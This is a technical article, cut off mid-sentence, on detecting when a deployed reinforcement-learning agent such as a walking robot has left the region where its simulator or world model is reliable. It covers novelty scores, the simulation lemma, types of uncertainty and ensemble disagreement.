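# Detecting When a Deployed Agent Has Left the Competence Region of Its Simulator or World Model

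## What a competence region is and how an agent leaves it

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy, the rule it uses to choose what to do next. The policy is usually a neural network. Trial and error on a real robot or road is slow and breaks things, so engineers do much of the training in a simulator, a program that computes what happens after each action. Some simulators consist of hand-written physics. Others are world models, which are neural networks trained on recorded experience to predict the next state or observation from past observations and an action.

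After training, an agent is typically deployed with its policy frozen. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call this pattern train-then-fix, and their examples range from Go programs to controllers for stratospheric balloons and fusion reactors. A frozen policy retains the simulator's errors and the gaps in its training. A run-time detector is meant to recognize, while the agent is acting, when it has reached a situation where those errors and gaps matter. At each step, the detector computes a number, such as how unusual the input is or how far off the last forecast was, and raises an alarm when the number passes a threshold. The agent can then stop, or hand control to a simpler program or a person.

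Suppose a four-legged robot learns to walk in a simulator whose ground is flat, dry and rigid, and its owner then sends it outdoors. Fifty times a second, its policy turns sensor readings of joint angles, body tilt and foot forces into motor commands. Some of the simulator's faults are predictable. Friction, mass and inertia are hard to model precisely, real parts wear, and real sensors and motors respond with delays that simulation may not reproduce (Behdin et al.).

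### Competence and familiarity

The robot's competence region is the set of situations in which the simulator is accurate enough, and training was thorough enough, for the policy to perform acceptably. This region overlaps with the training distribution, the range of situations that training actually produced, but neither contains the other. The policy may therefore still perform acceptably in a situation that is out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning one that training would rarely or never have produced.

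An unusual input can be harmless. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, give the example of a television playing static in the background. A simulator that leaves out the static predicts the picture badly but predicts the consequences of every policy perfectly, because the static doesn't affect the agent's reward. They therefore prefer to judge a simulator by V, the total reward a policy can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. A simulator is good if, for every policy of interest, V in the simulator is close to V in the world.

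An agent can also fail in a familiar situation. According to the same paper, a model can be right 99% of the time and still be wrong about one crucial transition, and a reinforcement learner tends to find and exploit such errors because it is a powerful optimiser. Our robot might have found a gait that gains speed from a flaw in how the simulator computes foot contact. Outdoors, it would fall over in the posture it had practised most, even though that posture is in the middle of its training distribution.

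*A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes distributional shift from a model's domain of competence. A distributional shift occurs when test data come from a different source than training data, while the domain of competence is where a particular model's individual predictions deserve confidence. A model can be incompetent without any shift, on inputs so rare that the finite training set hardly covered them. Competence also depends on how the model is used. For example, a delivery drone's failure to detect a distant bird of an unknown species is much less likely to cause a collision than its failure to detect a nearby tree. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues conclude that engineers should judge the whole robot rather than each network separately, over single decisions, whole missions, and the months in which a fleet collects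 data and its makers retrain it. Judging the whole robot also helps in practice, because a second sensor or a cross-check between modules may expose an error that the network's own input does not.

The term "competence region" comes from image classification. In *Finding Competence Regions in Domain Generalization*, Müller, Radev and colleagues (2023) give each image an incompetence score, such as its distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal features. The competence region is the set of all inputs that score below a threshold, which they set so that 95% of the training data fall inside. They want to keep out-of-distribution (OOD) images that the classifier can still handle. In their introductory example, a classifier trained on art, photographs and sketches had to label cartoons, all of which were strictly OOD. It labeled nine out of nine correctly among those with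 the lowest scores and two out of nine among those with the highest. Across 32 such tasks, accuracy generally fell as the score rose, but in some domains it fell too slowly for the gain in accuracy to justify rejecting images.

Their definition has the advantage that a computer can apply it, but it defines the region by a score instead of by performance. If the score ranks situations badly, the region's border is wrong, and the definition provides no way to detect the error. For a robot, it seems safer to define the region by performance and treat every score as an estimate of that performance. Under this definition, a detector's success at spotting novelty does not establish how well it predicts failure.

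### Three ways of leaving

The most obvious way for an agent to leave its competence region is to enter an unfamiliar state. On a steep bank, the robot's body tilts by thirty degrees and its joints reach angles they never needed on flat ground. The sensor readings are unusual from the first moment, so comparing a single reading with the training data can reveal the problem before it causes harm. Some sensor faults are just as obvious. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes an anomaly that sets some coordinates of the state to exactly zero. Clean data rarely contain that value, so the combined reading falls far outside the normal range.

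Wet leaves are harder to detect because the robot stands level, its joints are at ordinary angles, and each reading taken alone could have come from the simulator. The dynamics have changed, so the same motor command from the same posture now leads to a different next posture. This change shows up in the transition (the triple of state, action and next state), and a detector that looks at states one at a time may miss it until the robot is already sliding. Worn motors have the same effect more slowly. Researchers distinguish sensory anomalies, which alter what the agent observes but not the dynamics, from semantic anomalies, which alter the dynamics. *DEEDEE* (2025) gives changes in wind or gravity as examples of semantic anomalies, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives a change in the friction of a car's tyres.

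There is some direct evidence that changed dynamics are harder to catch. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) ran eight detectors against nine kinds of artificial anomaly in LunarLander, a small game in which the agent lands a spacecraft. Several detectors identified corrupted observations and abrupt regime switches with high accuracy, but delayed observations and dynamics that changed only in combination with certain actions remained difficult to detect. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility*, which adapts the same nine anomalies, argues that action-dependent changes are difficult because a detector that ignores actions encounters them only intermittently, whereas one that takes actions into account gets a coherent signal exactly when the change applies. It also notes that a gradual change looks almost normal at first, so detectors that look for momentary outliers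 respond late. One trained policy in one simple game is weak evidence for a general ranking of detectors, but the difficulty with action-dependent changes follows from how those changes work and should carry over to other settings.

The remaining way an agent leaves its competence region is through a variable that matters but that the simulator never represented. Our robot's simulated ground could not break. Outdoors, the robot crosses a rotten boardwalk that is flat, dry and firm underfoot until a plank gives way. Neither its sensors nor its training data recorded the strength of the wood. The readings look normal and the predictions are accurate until the plank breaks, when it is too late for a warning to help. Some failures may not show up in the readings at all. The simulator also contained no bystanders, so if the robot passes too close to a small child, its joint angles and foot forces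 may stay normal throughout. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* that once a learned state has dropped such a variable, no risk score computed downstream can reliably recover it. This limits every signal that a detector derives from the agent's own model and sensors.

### Known states in E3 and R-max

Reinforcement-learning theory has had a precise version of the competence region for more than twenty years. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describe an algorithm, E3 (for Explicit Explore or Exploit), whose agent starts with no model and builds one by counting. In every state it records the average reward and how often each action led to each next state. A state becomes known once the agent has tried every action there at least m times, where, up to a constant factor,

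m = (N · T · G / ε)⁴ · Var · log(1/δ).

Here N is the number of states, T is the number of steps the agent plans ahead, G is the largest return possible over those steps, ε is the error the agent tolerates in its predicted return, Var is the largest variance of the rewards, and δ is the accepted chance that the estimates are still off. Because T is raised to the fourth power, an agent that plans twice as far ahead needs at least sixteen times as many visits.

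The agent then plans in a reduced model. Transitions between known states keep their estimated probabilities, and every transition that leaves the known set leads instead to one extra state that gives no reward and has no exit. Kearns and Singh prove that this model always has either a policy that achieves a nearly optimal return while staying among known states, or a policy with a good chance of soon reaching the extra state, which corresponds to reaching an unknown state in the real world. *R-max* (Brafman and Tennenholtz, 2002) introduced a simpler successor that achieves the same end. It flags each action in each state as known or unknown and treats the unknown ones as giving the maximum reward, so that an agent seeking reward tries them.

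Both algorithms identify the limits of the agent's competence so that it can explore beyond them. A robot working among people has reason to avoid unknown states instead. Offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record and cannot explore, takes a similar approach. Dann and colleagues describe such methods as penalising actions that depart from the recorded data.

Visit counts can detect the first way of leaving but not the others, since a state with no visits is unknown by definition. E3 never reclassifies a known state as unknown, so if the leaves get wet after the robot has made its m visits, the state is still marked as known. Both algorithms also assume that the agent can tell which state it is in. Kearns and Singh concede that this may be impractical, and Brafman and Tennenholtz list it as a central assumption. A robot that can't measure rot would treat sound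 and rotten planks as the same state and combine their visit counts. Joint angles also vary continuously, so a real robot hardly ever visits the same state twice. Detectors now in use therefore replace the count with some measure of distance, disagreement or error.

### How a small model error grows

E3 needs so many visits because of a result that Kearns and Singh call the simulation lemma. According to the lemma, if a model is close enough to the world at every step, any policy earns nearly the same return in both. The important question is how close the model has to be.

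Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let γ, the discount factor, be the weight of the next step's reward relative to this one's. With γ = 0.99 a perfect run is worth 1/(1 − γ) = 100. Let d be the one-step error of the model in total variation, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that model and world give to any event at the next step. If the model has the rewards right, the classical form of the lemma bounds the difference in value, for every policy and every starting state, by

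|V_world − V_sim| ≤ γ · d / (1 − γ)².

When d = 0.01, the right-hand side is 99, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing about the long run, even if the model is within one percentage point of the truth at every step.

That figure is somewhat too gloomy. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, show that the classical proof lets the model misplace a fresh share of probability at every step, until it has misplaced more than there is. They keep track instead of the overlap between the two distributions, which shrinks by a factor of at most 1 − d per step, and arrive at

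|V_world − V_sim| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − d)).

The two formulas give, for γ = 0.99:

| One-step error d | Classical bound (of 100) | Tight bound (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 |

The bound cannot be tightened further, because Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches it exactly. The case needs only two states, which for our robot could be upright, with reward 1, and fallen, with reward 0 and no way of getting up. In the simulator, an upright robot stays upright forever, and its value is 100. In the world, it falls with probability 0.01 at each step, an error that would be hard to notice in any single step, and its expected value is 50.3, about half as much. The chance that it is still upright after a hundred steps, or two seconds of walking, is about 37%.

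A policy chosen in the wrong model can fall short of the best real-world policy by up to twice the bound on evaluation error. At d = 0.01, that is again nearly the largest possible loss.

The lemma describes the worst case and requires the error to be small in all states, including those the robot never enters. Dann and colleagues therefore recommend weighting a model's errors by how often the policies of interest visit each state. This is a more useful way to think about a trained robot, but the robot may visit different states in the world than it did in simulation.

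### Two kinds of uncertainty

Some of a model's uncertainty is aleatoric, meaning it comes from randomness in the environment itself. When the robot walks on loose gravel, stones roll under its feet slightly differently each time, and more data would not make this predictable. Uncertainty that comes from a lack of data is called epistemic. If the robot has never walked in mud, its uncertainty about mud is of this kind, and a few hours of walking in it would reduce that uncertainty.

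Leaving the competence region is mainly a matter of epistemic uncertainty. A detector that responds to total uncertainty will raise an alarm on gravel, where the policy may cope well, and raising the threshold to prevent that alarm may make the detector miss mud. Researchers are therefore interested in signals that isolate epistemic uncertainty.

A missing variable complicates this division. Suppose a world model learns from walks over both dry and wet stone, with no sensor for moisture. The same command from the same posture sometimes leads to a grip and sometimes to a slip, so the model learns a wide spread of outcomes. That spread looks aleatoric, although a moisture sensor would remove most of it. If the records include no wet stone, the model's forecast there is narrow and confident. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that calibration, which adjusts stated probabilities to match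 observed frequencies, cannot recover a hazard outside the set of hypotheses the model can represent.

### Detection inside a control loop

Much of the work on OOD detection was developed for image classifiers, and it does not transfer cleanly to policies because a policy, unlike a classifier, helps generate its own inputs, as Mittag and colleagues stress. Each action changes the next state and therefore the distribution of later states. A misjudged step leaves a robot in an odd posture, where the policy has had less practice, so the next step is more likely to be wrong too. An agent can also use its influence over its inputs to make shifts rarer. Sinha and colleagues propose, for example, that a drone fly gently where its model is based on little data.

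Consecutive inputs in a loop also tend to be similar. Sinha and colleagues give the example of a car trained on shuffled images from every kind of weather that meets only one kind on a given trip. Statistical guarantees that assume independent samples do not directly apply to such a stream. Ten minutes on one lawn gives our robot 30,000 readings, but perhaps only one independent sample of what lawns are like. A classifier can also reject an image and wait for the next, while a robot on a slope has to keep choosing actions, even if it chooses to stand still.

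The loop also complicates testing. Mittag and colleagues could add some anomalies, such as noise in the readings, to recordings of normal runs. They had to run the simulation live to test altered actions or dynamics, because the later states in a recording would no longer fit the actions that led to them.

A false alarm is an alarm inside the competence region, and a missed detection is the absence of an alarm outside it. Experimenters usually know only when they switched an anomaly on, so they count every alarm after that moment as correct, including alarms about changes the policy would have handled. The rates also need a unit, because a false-alarm rate of 1% per step means one false alarm every two seconds, on average, for a robot that makes fifty decisions a second.

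AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, allows scores to be compared without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal case scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation. Some scores drift during a run even when nothing is wrong, so Mittag and colleagues compare abnormal scores only with normal scores from the same time step.

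Detection delay is the time from the start of the change to the alarm, and it can be long even when AUROC is high. If a fault lasts 500 steps and the score is uninformative for the first 50 but separates faulty from normal steps perfectly afterwards, the AUROC is 0.95. At 50 steps per second, the alarm still comes a second after the fault began, by which time a robot that has lost its footing may already have fallen.

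## Novelty scores: how far an input lies from the training data

The simplest detectors use only the agent's input and measure how much it differs from the training data. Each needs a summary of the training inputs, a measure of distance from that summary, and a threshold, such as the value that 99% of held-out training inputs stay below. The methods differ in how they measure distance and in what they compare, which may be raw sensor readings, camera images, a network's internal activations, or statistics of the last few steps.

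### Five ways to compute a score

The Mahalanobis distance extends the familiar practice of counting standard deviations from the mean to several variables at once. Let μ be the mean of the training inputs and Σ their covariance matrix, which records how much each variable varies and how strongly each pair varies together. The distance of a new input x is

D(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

Take the hip and knee of one leg of the walking robot. Suppose that in simulation the hip angle averages 30° and the knee angle 60°, that both have a standard deviation of 10°, and that their correlation is 0.8 because the robot tends to bend them together. Each variance is then 100 and the covariance is 80. If the hip deviates from its mean by a degrees and the knee by b degrees, the formula becomes

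D² = (100a² − 160ab + 100b²) / 3600.

When both joints are 10° above average, D² = (10,000 − 16,000 + 10,000) / 3600 = 1.11, so D = 1.05. When the hip is 10° above average and the knee 10° below, the middle term changes sign, so D² = 10 and D = 3.16. In both cases each joint is one standard deviation from its mean, so a check on each joint separately would pass both readings. If the training data follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, 57% of them score higher than the first reading and 0.7% score higher than the second. At fifty readings a second, an alarm set at the second reading's score would go off about every three seconds in normal walking.

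The Mahalanobis distance works poorly when the training data form several clusters. For example, the joint angles of a robot that learned both to trot and to crawl form two clusters, and their overall mean may be a posture that neither gait produces, yet that posture would get a novelty score of zero.

Nearest-neighbour scores avoid this problem. The detector stores the training inputs and computes

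dₖ(x) = ‖x − x₍ₖ₎‖,

where x₍ₖ₎ is the k-th closest of them. With k = 10, say, a single stray reading in the training data cannot make its surroundings look familiar. The drawback is cost. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (2018) calls the method impractical for many real applications because it has to go through the training set for every new input. Ten hours of walking at fifty readings a second gives 1.8 million of them. The result also depends on units, since a difference of 10 may be large in degrees and negligible in newtons.

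A density estimate is a function p(x) that is high where training data are plentiful, and the score is −log p(x). One common choice is a Gaussian mixture,

p(x) = Σⱼ wⱼ N(x; μⱼ, Σⱼ),

which adds up several bell-shaped clusters with weights wⱼ. With a single cluster the score equals ½D² plus a constant, so it ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does. For images, researchers often use a normalizing flow, a neural network f that maps inputs reversibly onto a standard Gaussian. Its log-density is log N(f(x); 0, I) + log |det ∂f/∂x|, where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or squeezes space around x.

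An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input and then tries to restore it. An encoder e turns the image into a much shorter list of numbers, a decoder h turns that list back into an image, and the score is the reconstruction error

‖x − h(e(x))‖².

The short list cannot hold everything, so training pushes the network to use its capacity for patterns common in the training images. The hope is that the network will restore other images badly.

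*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) introduced random network distillation as a way to reward agents for visiting new states. The method uses two networks, f, which keeps its random initial weights, and g, which learns to reproduce the output of f on the training inputs. The score for a new input x is ‖g(x) − f(x)‖², which is small when x resembles the inputs g was trained on. Randomness in the environment doesn't inflate the score, because f always gives the same output for the same input. The method fails on inputs outside the training data where g still matches f closely.

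### Novelty as a reason to slow down

An early use of such a score in robotics shows how a detector can help when the fallback is good. A robot driving through unknown terrain must decide how fast to approach places it cannot yet see. In an earlier paper, Richter, Vega-Brown and Roy describe the usual cautious rule, which requires the planner to ensure that its path will stay free of collisions for all time, often by keeping an obstacle-free emergency stop available. This is safe but slow, because the robot must treat every blind corner as if there were an obstacle behind it.

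*Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (Richter and Roy, 2017) uses a neural network to predict collisions from camera images, so that a robot can drive faster where the scene resembles places where driving fast was safe. An autoencoder checks whether each image is familiar. If it is, the planner uses the network's prediction; otherwise, the robot returns to cautious driving and collects training data as it goes. In familiar types of environment, the robot navigated 50% faster than the cautious baseline. Richter's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous navigation in unknown environments using machine learning*, adds that the robot can start with no training and gradually widen the set of environments it recognizes.

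A false alarm in this design only slows the robot down. A missed detection is more serious because the robot then drives fast on a prediction that may be wrong. Richter and Roy's claim that the system can be deployed in arbitrary environments, without concern for whether its training was appropriate, holds only if the autoencoder flags every image that the collision network would misjudge. The two networks do different jobs, so they won't necessarily fail on the same images.

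*Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) tested how well reconstruction error predicts failures in simulated cars. The researchers ran a detector called SelfOracle in 72 simulations, adding rain, snow and changes between day and night that were absent from the driving networks' training data. SelfOracle predicted 77% of the crashes and departures from the road, up to six seconds ahead, with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions. However, snow and darkness alter most of an image, while a small unfamiliar object on a sunny road might barely change the total error.

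A score can also arrive too late. Duckietown's *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* describes an experiment on a low-cost robot car with a small computer and no graphics processor. Its detector was a variational autoencoder, whose encoder gives a mean mᵢ and variance sᵢ² for each number in the compressed description. The training procedure keeps these close to a standard Gaussian, and the score measures how far an image pulls them away:

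½ Σᵢ (mᵢ² + sᵢ² − 1 − ln sᵢ²).

The experimenters placed an obstacle absent from the training images on a straight track and set the robot to brake once the score passed the threshold. Over 40 runs, it stopped 14.5 cm short of the obstacle on average, but it hit the obstacle in five of them. In all five, the last recorded score was above the threshold, but the signal reached the motors too late. The last two computations in these runs had taken longer than the median. A lower threshold would have prevented collisions but caused more needless stops.

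### Scores for policies trained in simulation

A policy trained in simulation may receive real-world inputs unlike those it trained on. Engineers often use domain randomization, which randomly varies textures, lighting or physics during training, in the hope that reality will resemble one more variation. *Validate on Sim, Detect on Real* (Leibovich, Jacob and colleagues, 2021) uses a novelty score to test whether it does before the policy is put on a robot.

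They trained 60 policies to grasp and lift a 4 cm cube with a robot arm, using 20 settings for randomizing images. For each policy, they recorded the activations of one network layer in simulation and fitted a Gaussian mixture to them. They then fed 100 real camera observations through the policy and took the average log-density of the resulting activations as its familiarity score. A second score measured how well the policy performed in simulated worlds held out from training. They rescaled both scores to between 0 and 1 and multiplied them. To find the true ranking, they had the real arm attempt 49 grasps with each policy. Success rates averaged 30% and ranged from 0% to 92%.

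The familiarity score alone could be inaccurate and depended heavily on details of the method. The team built 225 rankings with different layers, mixtures and measures of success. The product of familiarity and simulated performance agreed better with the true ranking than simulated performance alone in 87% of them, and better than familiarity alone in 86%. Adding familiarity improved the rank correlation by 53% on average when the held-out worlds had no randomization, but by only 5% when they were heavily randomized. A hard test in simulation therefore captured most of what the familiarity score could contribute. The team did not try the score as a run-time alarm, which would have to judge single images instead of averaging over a hundred.

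Some faults only become visible over time. A smudge on a lens shifts many readings in a row, and any one of them may look like ordinary noise. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, built a detector for such cases called DEXTER. It works in these steps:

1. Take the last ten values of one state variable, such as a joint angle.
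2. Compute a large set of statistics from them, including the extremes, the number of peaks, correlations between successive values and the frequency spectrum. According to *DEEDEE*, there are 794.
3. Pass the statistics to an isolation forest, a collection of trees that split the training data at random values. An unusual point ends up alone after few splits, so a short path through the trees means a high score.
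4. Repeat for every state variable and average the scores.

Tests of DEXTER added noise to the state or its observation, then made the noise correlated in time partway through a run. In the simplest correlated version, each noise value is Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ, where εₜ is fresh noise and φ sets how much of the last value carries over. When the agent observed only the noise, DEXTER reached an AUROC of 0.89, and its alarm came after about 20 steps on average. With noisy observations in Cartpole, a game of balancing a pole on a moving cart, AUROC ranged from 0.81 to 0.93. In Reacher, a simulated arm with a target to touch, AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.63 when the noise was correlated only at every second step. DEXTER was also slow to detect severe, abrupt changes, which a detector based on prediction error often caught within three steps in Cartpole.

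DEEDEE, introduced in 2025, replaces the 794 statistics with two. One is the mean of the ten-step window. The other compares the last value with the earlier ones:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σᵢ (x_last − xᵢ)²,

with s and σ as tuning constants. The rest of the procedure is the same. Across 24 settings with correlated noise in Cartpole and Reacher, DEEDEE's published AUROC was higher than DEXTER's in 16, equal in one and lower in seven. On 20 older tests, with changes such as a heavier body or a constant offset in the actions, it was lower in 12, often by only a point or so. DEEDEE's claim of about 1/600 of the compute fits the training times it reports, about two seconds against 20 minutes for 45 episodes of 100 steps. It does not report comparable times for scoring a new step, though computing two statistics should also be much cheaper than computing 794.

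DEEDEE detects correlation in time without measuring it. Its paper leaves the reason open, but some arithmetic suggests one. Suppose φ rises from 0 to 0.95, the value Nasvytis and colleagues use to illustrate their noise, while the size of the noise stays the same. Independent errors largely cancel over ten steps, whereas correlated errors tend to have the same sign, so the standard deviation of the window's mean almost triples. Successive values also lie closer together, so the expected value of d falls by nearly 80%. Both statistics therefore respond to the correlation, which suggests that DEEDEE's success might not extend to changes that affect neither statistic.

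DEXTER and DEEDEE score each variable separately, so in the hip and knee example, a hip 10° too high and a knee 10° too low would score as normal if each angle behaved normally over time. Averaging also weakens the signal from a fault in only one of many sensors. Nasvytis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test noise correlated across variables.

### Why an unfamiliar input can score as familiar

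Density estimates can fail to detect novel inputs, and these failures attracted particular attention because density seems the most principled of these scores. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained density models on small photographs of animals and vehicles and tested them on pictures of house numbers. The models assigned higher density to the house numbers than to the training photographs, so a detector that rejects low-density inputs would have accepted the house numbers more readily.

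Part of the explanation is that, in high dimensions, the point of highest density can be far from nearly all samples. In a Gaussian with 1,000 independent variables, each with mean 0 and variance 1, density is highest at the mean, but a typical sample has a squared distance from the mean of about 1,000 and a log-density about 500 lower. If a robot had very many sensor channels, a fault that made every channel report its average would therefore produce the lowest possible novelty score, under either a Mahalanobis distance or a density model. House numbers are smoother and less varied than photographs of animals, so they can fall in such a high-density region without resembling the training images. An alarm for unusually low novelty scores would catch the stuck sensors, but it would miss inputs that are unlike the training data but have typical scores.

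Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that even a model of the exact true density could fail, because density depends on how the data are represented. Suppose a drone records its speed v as a fraction of its top speed, and the density of v in training is 2v. A speed of 0.95 then has 19 times the density of a speed of 0.05, so slow flight looks anomalous. If the drone instead records v³, which is proportional to the power it uses to overcome air drag, the change-of-variables rule gives a density of 2v / (3v²) = 2 / (3v). Now the slower speed has 19 times the density of the faster one. Both records contain the same information and both densities are correct, but the densities rank the flights in opposite orders.

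Density scores can still be useful. An engineer may have good reasons to prefer one description, and the empirical results above show that they often work. But choosing a description requires an assumption about which differences matter, and a better density model cannot remove that assumption.

Autoencoders have a related weakness. A network that learns to restore edges, shadows and textures may also restore a new object made of them. A blank wall is easy to restore whether or not the training data included one. *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* therefore measures distance from the training data in the encoder's compressed description, where an image may be far away even if the decoder restores it well. This improves detection with little extra computation, provided the encoder gives new objects a distinctive description.

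### Choosing what to compare

One response to these failures is to use the likelihood ratio p(x)/q(x), where p is the density under a model of the training data and q is the density under a model of the alternative. Changing how the input is described multiplies both densities by the same factor, which cancels, so the ratio avoids the drone problem. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) obtain q by training a second model on randomly corrupted inputs, so that q captures general background statistics and the ratio emphasises what is specific to the training data. But choosing q means guessing what novelty looks like, and nobody has data from genuinely novel inputs to check the guess.

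Another response is to compare only features that matter for the task, as Leibovich and colleagues do with policy activations. For a network that steers a car, engineers can train the novelty detector on the parts of the image that most influence the steering, which should reduce false alarms about irrelevant scenery. But this approach also discards information the network did not need to represent during training, which for the walking robot may include the difference between wet and dry leaves.

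Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling*, found a similar loss of information inside world models. In their first example, a simulated vehicle with an overhead view of the scene steers around an obstacle at constant speed. They trained a world model on runs without collisions. The data included many positions near the obstacle, but the vehicle had steered safely in each one, so there was little evidence of what other steering would do there. As a result, the model's predictions hardly depended on steering. Given a command to turn into the obstacle, the model predicted a next latent state (its compact internal description of the situation) much like those after a safe turn. The prediction was badly wrong, but its nearest-neighbour novelty score was low.

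They also prove when this must happen. Let c be the distance between a new command and a recorded one. Suppose that, within some range of c, the true next state moves by at least m·c and the predicted one by at most L·c, with L smaller than m. Suppose also that the score changes by at most K per unit of change in the prediction, that the recorded command scores an amount A below the threshold, and that the model's error on it is e. Every command in that range with

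(E + e) / (m − L) < c ≤ A / (K·L)

then passes the detector with a prediction error above E. Let m = 1, K = 1, A = 0.05, e = 0.02 and E = 0.3. If the model is unresponsive, with L = 0.1, every command between 0.36 and 0.5 away from the recorded one passes with an error above 0.3. If L = 0.8, the lower limit becomes 1.6 and the upper limit 0.06, so the guaranteed failure disappears. Other failures remain possible.

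Yu and colleagues' remedy changes the world model, not the detector. During training, they penalize the model where its predicted state F responds too weakly to the command u, as measured by the squared size of the derivative ∂F/∂u. They apply the penalty only to the recorded transitions with the closest neighbours, because forcing a strong response where data are sparse could make predictions worse. The penalty encourages the model to respond to the command but doesn't ensure that the response is correct.

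To test the effect, they let a policy choose commands at random and replaced each command whose score exceeded a threshold. They did 200 runs in simulation and 50 with a real robot, whose world model was trained on an hour of collision-free driving by a human operator. Besides nearest neighbours, they tried flow matching, a density method that learns a flow to a Gaussian, and the disagreement among several separately trained models. The table gives the share of runs without a collision.

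| Score | Simulation, ordinary model | Simulation, with penalty | Robot, ordinary model | Robot, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 60% | 80% | 24% | 38% |
| Flow matching | 91% | 96% | 90% | 100% |
| Model disagreement | 38% | 44% | 15% | 75% |

The penalty helped in every case, but the choice of score often mattered more. On the robot, the nearest-neighbour filter with the ordinary model rejected fewer than 5% of the random commands, and three quarters of the runs failed. Yu and colleagues attribute this filter's poor result to real visual variation that the training data could not cover. The disagreement figures for the robot are not directly comparable with the others because the disagreement filter also looked many steps ahead.

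These experiments concern unfamiliar commands in a largely familiar scene. Yu and colleagues leave changes in the scene itself to future work.

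## Disagreement between models as a sign of missing knowledge

An engineer can train several models on the same task, give them the same input, and measure how much their predictions differ. Researchers call this spread ensemble disagreement and use it to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The method doesn't require choosing a distance between inputs, but the engineer still has to choose how to measure differences between outputs.

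The standard version is the deep ensemble, which Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell introduced in 2017. An engineer trains the same neural network several times, often five, with different random initial weights and the data in a different order each time. Training pushes every copy towards the same recorded outcomes where data are dense, so the copies agree there. When there are few data, many functions fit the records equally well, and chance determines which one each copy learns.

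Fitting straight lines shows the effect exactly. Suppose an engineer predicts how far the walking robot's foot will slip from the steepness of the slope. Let x be the steepness, in standard deviations from its training average, and let σ be the standard deviation of the random variation in slip. If the engineer fits many lines, each to its own set of n recordings, their predictions at x have a standard deviation of about

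s(x) = σ √((1 + x²) / n).

With σ = 1 cm and n = 100, the spread is 0.1 cm on an average slope and 0.51 cm on a slope five standard deviations steeper.

### Splitting the uncertainty

Each member i of a deep ensemble usually outputs a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ² for the quantity it predicts. It learns both by minimizing the following loss over the recorded outcomes y:

(y − μᵢ)² / (2σᵢ²) + ½ log σᵢ².

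The first term is large if the stated variance is too small for the errors, and the second grows with the variance, so the best σᵢ² is the average squared error. If all M members have equal weight, the combined forecast has mean μ̄ = (1/M) Σᵢ μᵢ and variance

σ²_total = (1/M) Σᵢ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σᵢ (μᵢ − μ̄)².

The average of the ensemble members' predicted variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance between their predicted means estimates epistemic uncertainty. In the following example, five members forecast the robot's forward tilt in degrees half a second ahead. Their training data include lawns and gravel but no mud.

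| Ground | Means of the five forecasts | Variance within members | Variance between members | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.254 |
| Mud | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 0.25 | 4 | 4.25 |
| Gravel | 4.9, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.1 | 4 | 0.004 | 4.004 |

The combined forecast is 5° in all three cases, so it can't serve as a warning by itself. Mud and gravel also have nearly the same total variance. Only the variance between members distinguishes mud from the other two cases.

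A Gaussian process provides a similar estimate without training several networks. The engineer chooses a function k(x, x′) that states how strongly the outputs at two inputs should resemble each other. After training, the remaining variance of the predicted function at x is

k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ (K + σ²I)⁻¹ k(x),

where K holds the values of k between all pairs of training inputs, k(x) holds those between x and each training input, σ² is the noise variance and I is the identity matrix. Take a single noise-free recording and k = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a chosen length. The variance is zero at the recording, 63% of its maximum at distance ℓ, and 98% at 2ℓ. Exact computation takes time proportional to the cube of the number of recordings, which rules it out for hours of robot data.

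Two techniques make the members of an ensemble differ more. In bootstrapping, each member trains on a random sample of the records, drawn with replacement, which contains about 63% of the distinct records. Randomised prior functions, which Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer proposed in 2018, add a fixed random network to each member and train only the rest of it. Training makes the trained part cancel the random part near the data but doesn't constrain it far from the data, so the members keep their random differences there.

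### Keeping a policy close to the data

Disagreement has been most useful so far in offline reinforcement learning, when a policy trains inside a model learned from the recordings and can exploit that model's errors. MOPO (Model-Based Offline Policy Optimization), which Tianhe Yu and colleagues introduced in 2020, discourages this by replacing the reward r with

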